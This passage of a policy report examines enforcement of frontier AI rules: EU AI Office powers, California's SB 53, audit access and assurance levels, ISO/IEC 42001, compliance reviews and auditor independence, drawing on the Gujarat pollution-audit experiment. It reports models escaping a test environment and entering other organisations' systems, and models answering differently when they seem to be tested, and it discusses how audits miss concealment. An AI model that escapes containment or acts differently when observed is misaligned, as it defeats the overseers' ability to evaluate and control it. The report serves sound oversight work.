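Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose it, and each formal request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. This is very slow compared with the life of a model, but if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening proceedings. It can also reopen a closed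 case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

### What signing the code of practice changes

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same legal duties as one that doesn't, but the AI Office supervises it differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers have to report what measures they use instead and explain how these comply with the AI Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

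Signatories can withdraw at any time. One that expected to fail a review of its adherence could leave first, but it would then face the heavier supervision. When setting a fine, the Commission must also consider commitments made in the code. Article 101 does not specify whether mostly keeping these commitments lowers the fine or breaking them raises it.

Martino Lena objects that the code still lets developers decide what counts as an adequate justification, so the Office would be enforcing standards that it didn't set and can't easily compare. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which a developer has to make a value judgement, such as how to score refusals or when to stop testing. Developers could still make any choice, even a bad one, but they would have to disclose and explain it. A reviewer could then compare different developers' answers to the same question,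 which is hard to do now.

### The first requests, and who reads the answers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Asking all the companies at once was probably a good choice, because the Office can now compare developers and no company can complain of being singled out.

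The Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. This follows the Act's intended sequence of voluntary answers first and compulsory ones afterwards. On 11 September a Commission spokesman had already mentioned recalls "in extreme cases", quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone or ordered a recall by early December.

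The AI Office might have trouble acting on these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. If the exemption applies, the Office could struggle to act on some of the most alarming evidence about a model until the developer releases that model.

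Counts of the Office's staff differ because they cover different groups. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Politis reports 71 in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. It also reports that a scientific panel of 60 outside experts will support them. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

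The Office therefore has little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request. If a reviewer needs two hours to read a release record properly, one person would take about two years to read a sample of 59 from each of 30 companies, and that is only one of the checks. The Office will have to choose a few developers for a full review and rely on documents for the rest.

### California's enforcement

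In California, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so a customer or competitor who spots a breach has to persuade that office to act.

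For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A $1 million fine for one violation would hardly matter to that developer, so the deterrent depends largely on how a court counts violations. If Larkfield were large enough for the law to apply and skipped a required test before 40 releases, a court could count one violation or 40.

Unlike the AI Office, California has no power under SB 53 to evaluate models, so the Attorney General would depend on documents, incident reports and insiders. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The National Law Review adds that developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may not retaliate against employees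 who report safety risks. These employees may be the state's best source of evidence, for example that their team skipped a test. They can recover their lawyers' fees if they win a retaliation case.

California has yet to settle much of how SB 53 will work. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, Ziosi and colleagues list open questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters a lot for enforcement, because vague frameworks are hard to breach.

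### False claims of conformance

Consumer-protection law can apply to developers that no AI law covers. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The Commission has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield or its predecessor, two voluntary schemes for handling Europeans' personal data. Some had never completed certification, and others had let it lapse.

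A developer that still displayed its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in December, after it had expired in June, would be in much the same position. The Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, some of which allow penalties for a first violation.

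The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. It bans traders from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct, from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, and from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Breaking a code can also be a misleading practice if the trader advertised that it was bound by the code and the broken commitment was firm and "capable of being verified". But the directive protects only consumers. A hospital that bought Lark 3 because of a false claim would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

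These laws unintentionally encourage companies to make vague safety claims. "We test every model for biological risks before release" can be proved false, but "we take safety seriously" hardly ever can, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the second sentence. Buyers can counter this by writing the specific claim into the contract.

### What a developer gains by passing and loses by failing

Following a harmonised standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity, the strongest legal reward in the EU. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses, and the regulator can rebut it. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but the code does not create the presumption. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025)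 makes the same distinction. Martino Lena overstates the code's effect by describing it as creating a presumption of compliance. Signatories get lighter supervision and an easier way to demonstrate compliance, but the regulator can still find that they have not complied.

A pass can also give a developer access to a market, as it will for makers of high-risk systems in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models don't need approval before they sell, so a pass mostly helps them sell to customers who require a certificate.

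Some people want to go further and protect certified developers from lawsuits. Early versions of SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have given developers a defence in cases over injuries and property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Ohio has had a similar law for cybersecurity since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some claims over data breaches.

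Supporters argue that voluntary schemes attract few developers because they cost money and bring little in return, and that protection from a large lawsuit would change this. They say this protection would also give developers a clearer idea of what the law expects than waiting for a jury to decide what "reasonable care" means. Opponents reply that lawsuits are one of the few things that push developers to look for dangers the standard missed. They add that an injured person could go without compensation because of a certificate they had never heard of, and that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, since every certificate would bring the same protection.

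Whether a certificate should protect a developer against injury claims depends largely on how well it tracks safety. In cybersecurity, people can learn which controls work from decades of breaches. There is far less experience with severe risks from AI, and a certificate based mainly on whether policies exist would be a poor reason to reject a genuinely injured person's claim. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care is easier to defend. It would apply only to the assessed version and the assessed risks, and the developer would lose it by misleading the assessor.

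Under a purely voluntary scheme, a developer that fails may face few consequences. The scheme can refuse or withdraw its certificate, and customers whose contracts require one can leave. Investors and insurers may ask questions. In a later lawsuit, a claimant could use the findings to argue that the developer knew about the problem. But the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities carries no penalty, and outsiders may never learn that an auditor's report was bad. A developer can also let its certificate lapse and tell customers that it chose not to renew. A scheme can make failures harder to hide by publishing every refusal and withdrawal with the reason, and by requiring developers to agree to this before the assessment starts.

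## Independent audit, its access and its levels of assurance

Publishing refusals helps customers only if the assessor could have found a reason to refuse. An assessor who reads only what Larkfield chooses to send will rarely find one. An independent auditor should do better, because the developer lets the auditor test its models, look through its internal records and question its staff. This access usually comes from a contract rather than a law, so the developer can limit it.

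### What an auditor can do with access

The auditor can choose the tests. Larkfield's staff measured how often Lark 3 breaks into a network when it runs with its normal safeguards. An auditor might also test a version without those safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack can appear unable to. Larkfield has little reason to run that test itself if it expects a bad score. The auditor can also keep the questions secret, so that Larkfield can't train Lark 3 on the answers.

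Auditors can repeat the developer's internal evaluations, including unpublished ones. Suppose Larkfield ran 30 tests and published the 20 that went well. An outsider could repeat all 20 and find nothing wrong. An auditor with the full list would probably check the ten unpublished tests first.

Some useful records would never appear in an evidence package. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power. If a large block of computing is unexplained, the company may have trained a model without telling the auditor.

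Records are of limited use without people to explain them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value, so the reviewer should offer credibly anonymous interviews.

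Auditors and researchers classify access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. The first three kinds in this table are cumulative, and the last is separate. The definitions follow Brundage and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about Lark 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read the outputs | How often it completes a hacking task |
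| Grey-box | Some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning | Signs that it recognised the task as a test |
| White-box | The weights, the architecture and all internal activity | Internal signs of a skill that it doesn't show in tests |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents, versions without safeguards | Whether Larkfield trained it on the test questions |

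In January 2026 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often only for days. Some had low limits on the number of requests, or found that the developer had changed the model during testing, which invalidated their earlier results. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

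More access doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because a model may behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August, the AI lab Transluce reported an experiment that gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes referred to recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning doesn't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. An auditor working from Larkfield's offices should therefore run some of the tests under an ordinary customer's identity.

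### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" could describe two weeks of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. Fortune (2026) reports that they published the proposal alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits but also know better than most people what evaluators currently can't see.

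The table summarizes their proposal. An API is the interface programs use to send requests to a model, and a safety case is a document in which a developer argues from evidence that the risks of a system are acceptably low.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
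| **Access to models** | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, computing records | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed computing records | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure, plus weights, data and settings |
| **Access to the company** | Signed statements, organisation chart, a few key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Full access for several separately chosen teams, with inspections at short notice |
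| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous skills, limited red teaming | Repeating some internal tests, extensive red teaming, checking that customers use the tested model | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself |
| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous skills, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
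| **Cannot detect** | Skills that take expert effort to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| **Rough cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
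| **Ready by (January 2026 forecast)** | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

They describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

Larkfield's failure to repeat its hacking tests after giving Lark 3 a web browser shows what each higher level of assurance would add. An AAL-1 auditor might discover the dangerous skill by testing Lark 3 with the browser, but would accept without checking Larkfield's claim that its staff retest after every change. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the release records with the test logs and, if that release was in the sample, find that the test was missing. Suppose Larkfield also has an unfiltered model that only its staff use and that it has never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor could easily miss this model, while an AAL-3 auditor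 should notice the computing power it uses. If Larkfield had also tampered with the computing records, only an AAL-4 auditor would be likely to expose it.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly designed to find mistakes and carelessness. The two higher levels are also meant to detect deliberate deception, which is why they cost so much more. AAL-4 is modelled on arms-control treaty verification, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

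The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, though they are easy to misread as grades for the developer. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer therefore needs to know both the level and the conclusion, and should be suspicious of an advertisement that mentions only the level.

The scheme also combines several features that don't always occur together. An auditor might see a model's weights, as in AAL-3, but have only three weeks to study them, as in AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and leave their precise definition to later work. Until then, an auditor should report duration, access and scope separately, alongside the overall level, and claim no higher level than the weakest of the three supports.

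They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The first recommendation is modest, since Fortune describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that developers already use. The accord that six companies signed in September doesn't mention a level, so a company could meet its 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor for either a few weeks of API testing or several years of inspection. The contracts with auditors should specify the level.

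### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast for AAL-1 was the most likely to come true, because such audits had already taken place. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

They expected AAL-2 by the middle of 2026 if the industry invested in protecting developers' secrets and standardising audit methods. The access came a few months late and, at first, at one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Audit methods have still not been standardised, and Krywko reported in September that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

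METR published its first findings from this access on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In some ways the access went beyond AAL-2, but the assessment concentrated on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That is important for judging risk, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic meets a list of requirements. The level of assurance also depends on who is relying on the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence. That judgement mattered a good deal because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

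AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027. Anthropic's arrangement is a step towards it, because embedded evaluators are one of the simpler ways to provide the continuous monitoring AAL-3 requires. But AAL-3 also requires an engagement of several years, visibility into all the company's activities, and payment from someone other than the developer. No developer appears to have agreed to all of that. AAL-4 depends on hardware and cryptographic tools that were not ready for frontier models in January, and there is little public sign that they will be ready within a year.

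### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Buyers are more likely to come across an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than an AAL. The certifier assesses the company's management system for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 38 controls under nine objectives, in areas such as risk and impact assessment, data management and the life cycle of AI systems. A company doesn't necessarily apply all 38. It selects controls through a document called a Statement of Applicability, according to *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide from the software vendor CyberSaint. A buyer should ask for this document because it shows which controls the company left out.

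Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter check at least once a year. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) supplements the general rules for certifiers with rules for those who certify AI management systems. These rules are meant to make certifiers' work competent, consistent and reliable, but people who audit frontier models have no equally settled rules.

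At Larkfield, the certifier would look for a procedure for assessing risks, evidence that staff had used it on Lark 3, and minutes showing that managers had discussed the results. The certifier would not test whether Lark 3 could break into a network. If Lark 3's score on the hacking test rose from 12% to 60%, Larkfield could keep its certificate as long as staff recorded the new score, assessed the risk and had the right manager approve the release. A customer would be wrong to take the certificate, though accurate, as proof that Lark 3 is safe. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the EU AI Act, by contrast, focuses on individual systems.

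An AAL-1 audit has roughly the opposite strengths. It involves testing a model but provides little evidence about the rest of the company. A hospital choosing a supplier would learn more from both than from paying for a more thorough version of either. If it can have only one and is worried about dangerous behaviour, it should choose the audit.

### Reviewing whether a company follows its own safety framework

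A customer cannot tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a test of a model whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues propose a separate compliance review to check this. Their proposal does not cover adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. When they wrote, in May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to outside compliance reviews.

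They work through six design questions and suggest three versions of the review. The Big Four are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| What do they see? | High-level records, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, models and system logs |
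| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key customers and officials | A public summary, with details for key customers and officials |
| What if the company fails? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
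| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A team drawn from several kinds of firm makes sense because no single kind has all the skills an audit needs. The Big Four accounting firms are rated highly for compliance experience and for handling confidential information, but low for knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know frontier models well but, as of May 2025, had never done a compliance review. Law firms, consultancies, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each have some of the skills. A combined team costs more to set up and can leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, so one firm should lead it and sign the report.

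The proposal is most useful where it converts promises into controls. A framework might promise that the safety case for a model will stay accurate after release. That is hard for a reviewer to check directly, so Homewood and colleagues break it into five yes-or-no items, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls for each promise. But a company could do all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, because the people monitoring it might do it poorly.

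Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-step maturity scale. For a promise to predict when models will become dangerous, the first step is little or no forecasting, the third is consistent forecasting that managers use in their decisions, and the fifth is accuracy comparable to the world's best forecasters. Companies that use such scales often aim for the third step. A scale shows managers what to improve better than a list of yes-or-no answers does, but it costs more. Homewood and colleagues conclude that it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, which is a single threshold for passing.

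The minimalist version is too weak to support a public claim of compliance. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI would read organisation charts, compare them with vague promises and keep its findings private, and the company would be free to ignore them. Homewood and colleagues defend it as an achievable first step, and a company might well learn something from it. But they weigh the options mainly by their advantages and drawbacks for the company. A customer who reads "we have completed an independent compliance review" would learn almost nothing if the review was of this kind, and may not realise it. Nuclear plants may similarly disclose that their industry's own association reviewed them while the results stay confidential, but they also have to satisfy a government inspector.

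Even the middle version has a large loophole, because the company can choose which findings of noncompliance to accept. If Larkfield disagrees with the finding that it skipped the hacking tests, it doesn't have to delay anything. Homewood and colleagues suggest that, before the review begins, the company define the key areas and the actions it will delay. This helps, but letting an outside arbitrator settle disputed findings would help more.

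Annual reviews give staff a reason to behave well in the weeks beforehand. If reviews take place before each major release, staff are most careful when the risk is greatest. Companies are likely to resist these reviews because a bad finding could delay a launch, but they would probably resist less if the reviews were short and limited to the few most important controls.

### How much more a pass means after an audit

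How much confidence an audit adds depends on how often it passes a developer that does not meet the standard. The following comparison uses invented inputs.

Suppose 1,000 developers claim to meet a requirement, and 700 of them do. Self-assessment and audit each pass 95% of those 700. Self-assessment also passes 60% of the other 300, while audit passes 10%.

| | Self-assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|
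| Conforming developers that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Nonconforming developers that pass | 180 | 30 |
| All developers that pass | 845 | 695 |
| **Chance that a developer that passed conforms** | **79%** | **96%** |

Before any assessment, a buyer could be 70% sure that a developer conformed. A pass in self-assessment raises this only to 79%, because most of the nonconforming developers pass too. After an audit it is 96%. In general, if a share *c* of developers conform, and the method passes a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the rest, the chance that a developer that passed conforms is:

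*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

The advantage of an audit over self-assessment depends heavily on *c*. If 30% of developers conform, a developer that passes has a 40% chance of conforming after self-assessment and an 80% chance after an audit. If 95% conform, the figures are 97% and 99%, and a buyer might reasonably decide that the audit isn't worth the money unless a failure would be very serious.

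Nobody knows these inputs for frontier developers. The value of *c* differs between requirements, since publishing a safety framework is much easier than testing every release. It may also differ between the two groups, because developers that volunteer for an audit probably expect to pass. Part of the difference between audited and self-assessed developers would then come from who volunteered.

The value of *b* is even harder to measure, because that requires knowing which developers fail to conform, and the best way to find out is a deeper audit. An oversight body could get a partial answer by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If the second auditor often finds failures that the first missed, *b* is too high. But both auditors could miss the same failures, so agreement between them wouldn't prove that *b* is low.

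In aviation, Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX under authority delegated by the regulator, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, which suggests that a single value of *b* is too simple, because an auditor will catch an honest mistake more often than a deliberately hidden failure. Suppose that 100 of the 300 nonconforming developers hide their failures well enough for an audit to pass 60% of them, while it still passes 10% of the other 200. Then 80 nonconforming developers pass instead of 30, and the share of passing developers that conform falls from 96% to 89%. A buyer who suspects concealment would need an AAL-3 audit to bring that share back to 96%.

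### Cost, leaks, delay and the shortage of auditors

**Cost** is a weak objection for the largest developers. California's lighter rules stop applying above $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost a developer of that size 0.2% of its revenue. The time of senior engineers and lawyers is probably a greater burden than the fee. Small developers have a better case, because some costs are the same for companies of any size. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company first review itself, fix what it finds and appoint one person to deal with the auditors. If only careful developers pay for audits, careless ones gain an unfair advantage, which is an argument for making audits a condition of government contracts or a legal duty.

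Leaks are a more serious concern. An auditor who can see a model's weights or a company's security plans is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers outside suppliers in general, so it doesn't show how often auditors leak, but it does show that giving outsiders access carries a risk. Companies can vet auditors as they vet employees, record every file the auditors open, divide the most sensitive material among several people and keep it in a supervised room. Banks and defence companies already share secrets with auditors under such rules.

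Software may eventually reduce the need for trust. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of chips to run evaluations that kept both the model and the test questions confidential. The trial worked only on small models that no customer was using. For now, developers have a good reason to withhold their weights from most auditors, but a much weaker reason to withhold their test logs.

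The company's lawyers may also worry that a claimant will use the auditor's findings in court, but the company can avoid most of that risk by acting on those findings.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, but developers may update a model every few weeks. If every update had to wait for an audit, customers would also wait longer for security fixes. Auditors can avoid most of this delay by examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring changes to settings automatically. Only major findings, such as a missing test for dangerous capabilities, need to stop a release.

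The **shortage of skilled auditors** is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work it doesn't understand. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues propose combining specialist firms, training academic researchers to audit part-time and automating routine checks. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit.

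These measures will take longer than the few weeks the accord's signatories have left. Brundage and colleagues warn that corner-cutting is encouraged when demand for audits exceeds what the available auditors can do well. Six large companies are looking for auditors at once, so some may have to begin with an AAL-1 audit of one important system. That would be acceptable if they describe the audit accurately and set a date for a deeper one.

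## Keeping auditors independent and competent

Each of the six companies that promised to hire an auditor by 31 December will choose its own, and presumably pay it. Financial auditors and ISO certifiers work on the same terms, which give them a reason to be lenient. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from Larkfield and discovers that staff skipped the hacking tests after giving Lark 3 a web browser. If the firm calls this a major nonconformity, Larkfield may have to delay a product, and may hire another auditor next year. The firm could avoid this without lying, by grading the finding as minor or accepting Larkfield's explanation that the browser made little difference.

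A developer that can choose its auditor has an advantage even if every auditor is honest, because reasonable auditors interpret vague requirements differently. Suppose each of five firms has a 30% chance of interpreting them in a way that lets Larkfield pass, and Larkfield asks all five for their interpretations before signing a contract. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Larkfield could then hire a firm that would pass it, and customers would see the favourable report without learning about the other firms.

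A bad audit damages an audit firm's reputation only if somebody finds out about it. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the usual system, that firms will audit carefully to protect their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Enron's bankruptcy was impossible to miss, but an AI developer with weak controls might go years without a serious accident.

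### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid themselves. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

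The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed degrees in four relevant subjects and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

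The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
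- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% over the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

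The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows come from Duflo and colleagues' results. The other two follow from them, assuming auditors never failed a reading that met the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |
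| Chance that a reading was within the limit if the auditor passed it | about 66% | about 92% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figures for excessive readings are close to those in the earlier invented example, where self-assessment passed 60% of nonconforming developers and audit passed 10%. So Gujarat's old audits, though nominally independent, were about as informative as the self-assessment in that example.

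Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the difference came from their incentives, which depended on who chose, paid and checked them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits by having their water or electricity cut off.

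### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. They tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or back-checks. However, other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

The conflict of interest almost certainly exists in AI auditing, since it comes from the contract and has little to do with what the auditor measures. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings, which depend on judgement as AI audits do. The study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

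Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of an auditor's work, would be harder to use in AI safety audits than in pollution audits. A second team can repeat a pollution reading in a few days. It can also recount missing test records, or rerun a fixed test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a board committee supervises safety properly. If their pay depended on agreeing with the second team on such questions, auditors might try to guess that team's answer instead of giving their own judgment.

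The small number of AI auditors is another difficulty. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, so an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one. If an oversight body repeated a random fifth of all AI audits, an auditor who carries out two a year would face only a 36% chance that at least one would be repeated. Rechecking a fifth of the findings within every audit would be better.

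The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over, because it depended on a regulator that punished plants. The companies' September accord has no penalty, so a more truthful audit might make the report more accurate without changing the model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology making a similar point. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix deficiencies and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks.

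An unusually low price can be a sign of an inadequate audit, and customers can check prices without a new institution. In Gujarat, anyone who compared the price of an audit with the cost of taking the measurements could have guessed that something was wrong. AI audits at the second of the four assurance levels cost roughly $1 million, so a customer who learns that a developer paid $150,000 for one should ask which parts the auditor left out.

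### Remedies and their costs

The first two remedies in the table come from the experiment. Brundage and colleagues recommend most of the others for AI, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers shop for a lenient auditor | It needs several auditors that are competent and free of conflicts |
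| Pooled payment at a fixed fee | Auditors try to please the company that pays them | Somebody must collect the money and set a fee high enough for proper work |
| Rotation | Auditors get too comfortable with a client | Each new auditor may need months to learn how the company works |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors hope for a job with the developer, or judge work they did there | They exclude many of the few people with the right experience |
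| Published terms | Readers can't see the limits on an auditor's access and freedom to publish | They cost almost nothing, but leave the limits in place |
| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors win contracts | It takes time and money, and needs an agreed standard of competence |
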